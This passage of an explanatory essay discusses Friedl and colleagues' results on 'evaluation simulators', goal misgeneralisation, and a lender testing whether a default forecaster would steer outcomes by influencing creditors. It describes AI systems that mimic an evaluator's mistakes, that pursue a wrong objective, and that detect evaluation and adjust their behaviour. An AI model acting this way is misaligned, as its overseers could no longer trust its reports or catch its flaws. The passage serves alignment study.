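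Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that judges whether computer code is correct. Its diagram contains the true state of the code, the system's answer, a human engineer's judgement and a score for agreeing with the engineer. Suppose the engineer is right about every program used in training but would miss a subtle flaw in some harder program. A system that reports its own belief about the code and one that predicts the engineer's verdict would both score perfectly in training. Their answers would differ on the harder program, where the second would call the code correct despite having the information to recognise the flaw. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of system an evaluation simulator.

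They prove two results about a "robustly capable" system, meaning one that acts optimally however the distribution of cases changes:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system is an evaluation simulator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems may produce an evaluation simulator.

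The second result holds because the two systems behave identically on every training case, so feedback on behaviour cannot distinguish them. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. It also depends on the training method not favouring either system, which conflicts with the argument from simplicity. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings rather than only its behaviour.

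An evaluation simulator can forecast what the lender's clerks will write down, including when they would overlook a default that a firm had concealed, without trying to influence creditors. The link to steering comes from a more general lemma in the same paper. Suppose two objectives call for the same behaviour in every training situation, but pursuing one of them elsewhere leads to very poor results by the standard of the other. Training may then produce a system that competently pursues the wrong objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. When no one reads the forecasts during training, matching the default rate and choosing the report that scores best after creditors react call for the same behaviour. How poor the results are elsewhere depends on the firm, but no one can tell from the records which objective the forecaster has learned.

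Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems that are not agents, such as the Scientist AI. This doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues, who argue only that a dangerous predictor is improbable. Bengio and colleagues also concede that their design only partly solves the problem of getting a system to reveal what it knows.

### Checking a predictor whose diagram is clean

A missing path shows that a forecaster optimal for the objective in the diagram gains nothing from influencing the outcome. To conclude that a particular forecaster won't steer the outcome, the lender also needs evidence about which rule it learned. The lender could tell the forecaster that creditors will read its report and see whether the answer moves from 0.3 towards 1/6 or 0. The lender would have to use firms for which the rules give different reports, unlike the riskier firm, whose self-consistent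 and best-scoring reports were both 0.5.

A capable forecaster might realise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can already detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. The forecaster wouldn't need to intend any deception to pass this test. If it had learned to maximise its score and recognised that no creditor would see the report, it would answer 0.3, because that would be its best-scoring answer.

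Publishing real forecasts for a few small firms would avoid this difficulty. The lender could then reject a forecaster that reported 0 when the evidence indicated a higher risk. But if the lender kept whichever forecaster scored best in the trial, it would again be choosing a checkpoint by its results after publication.
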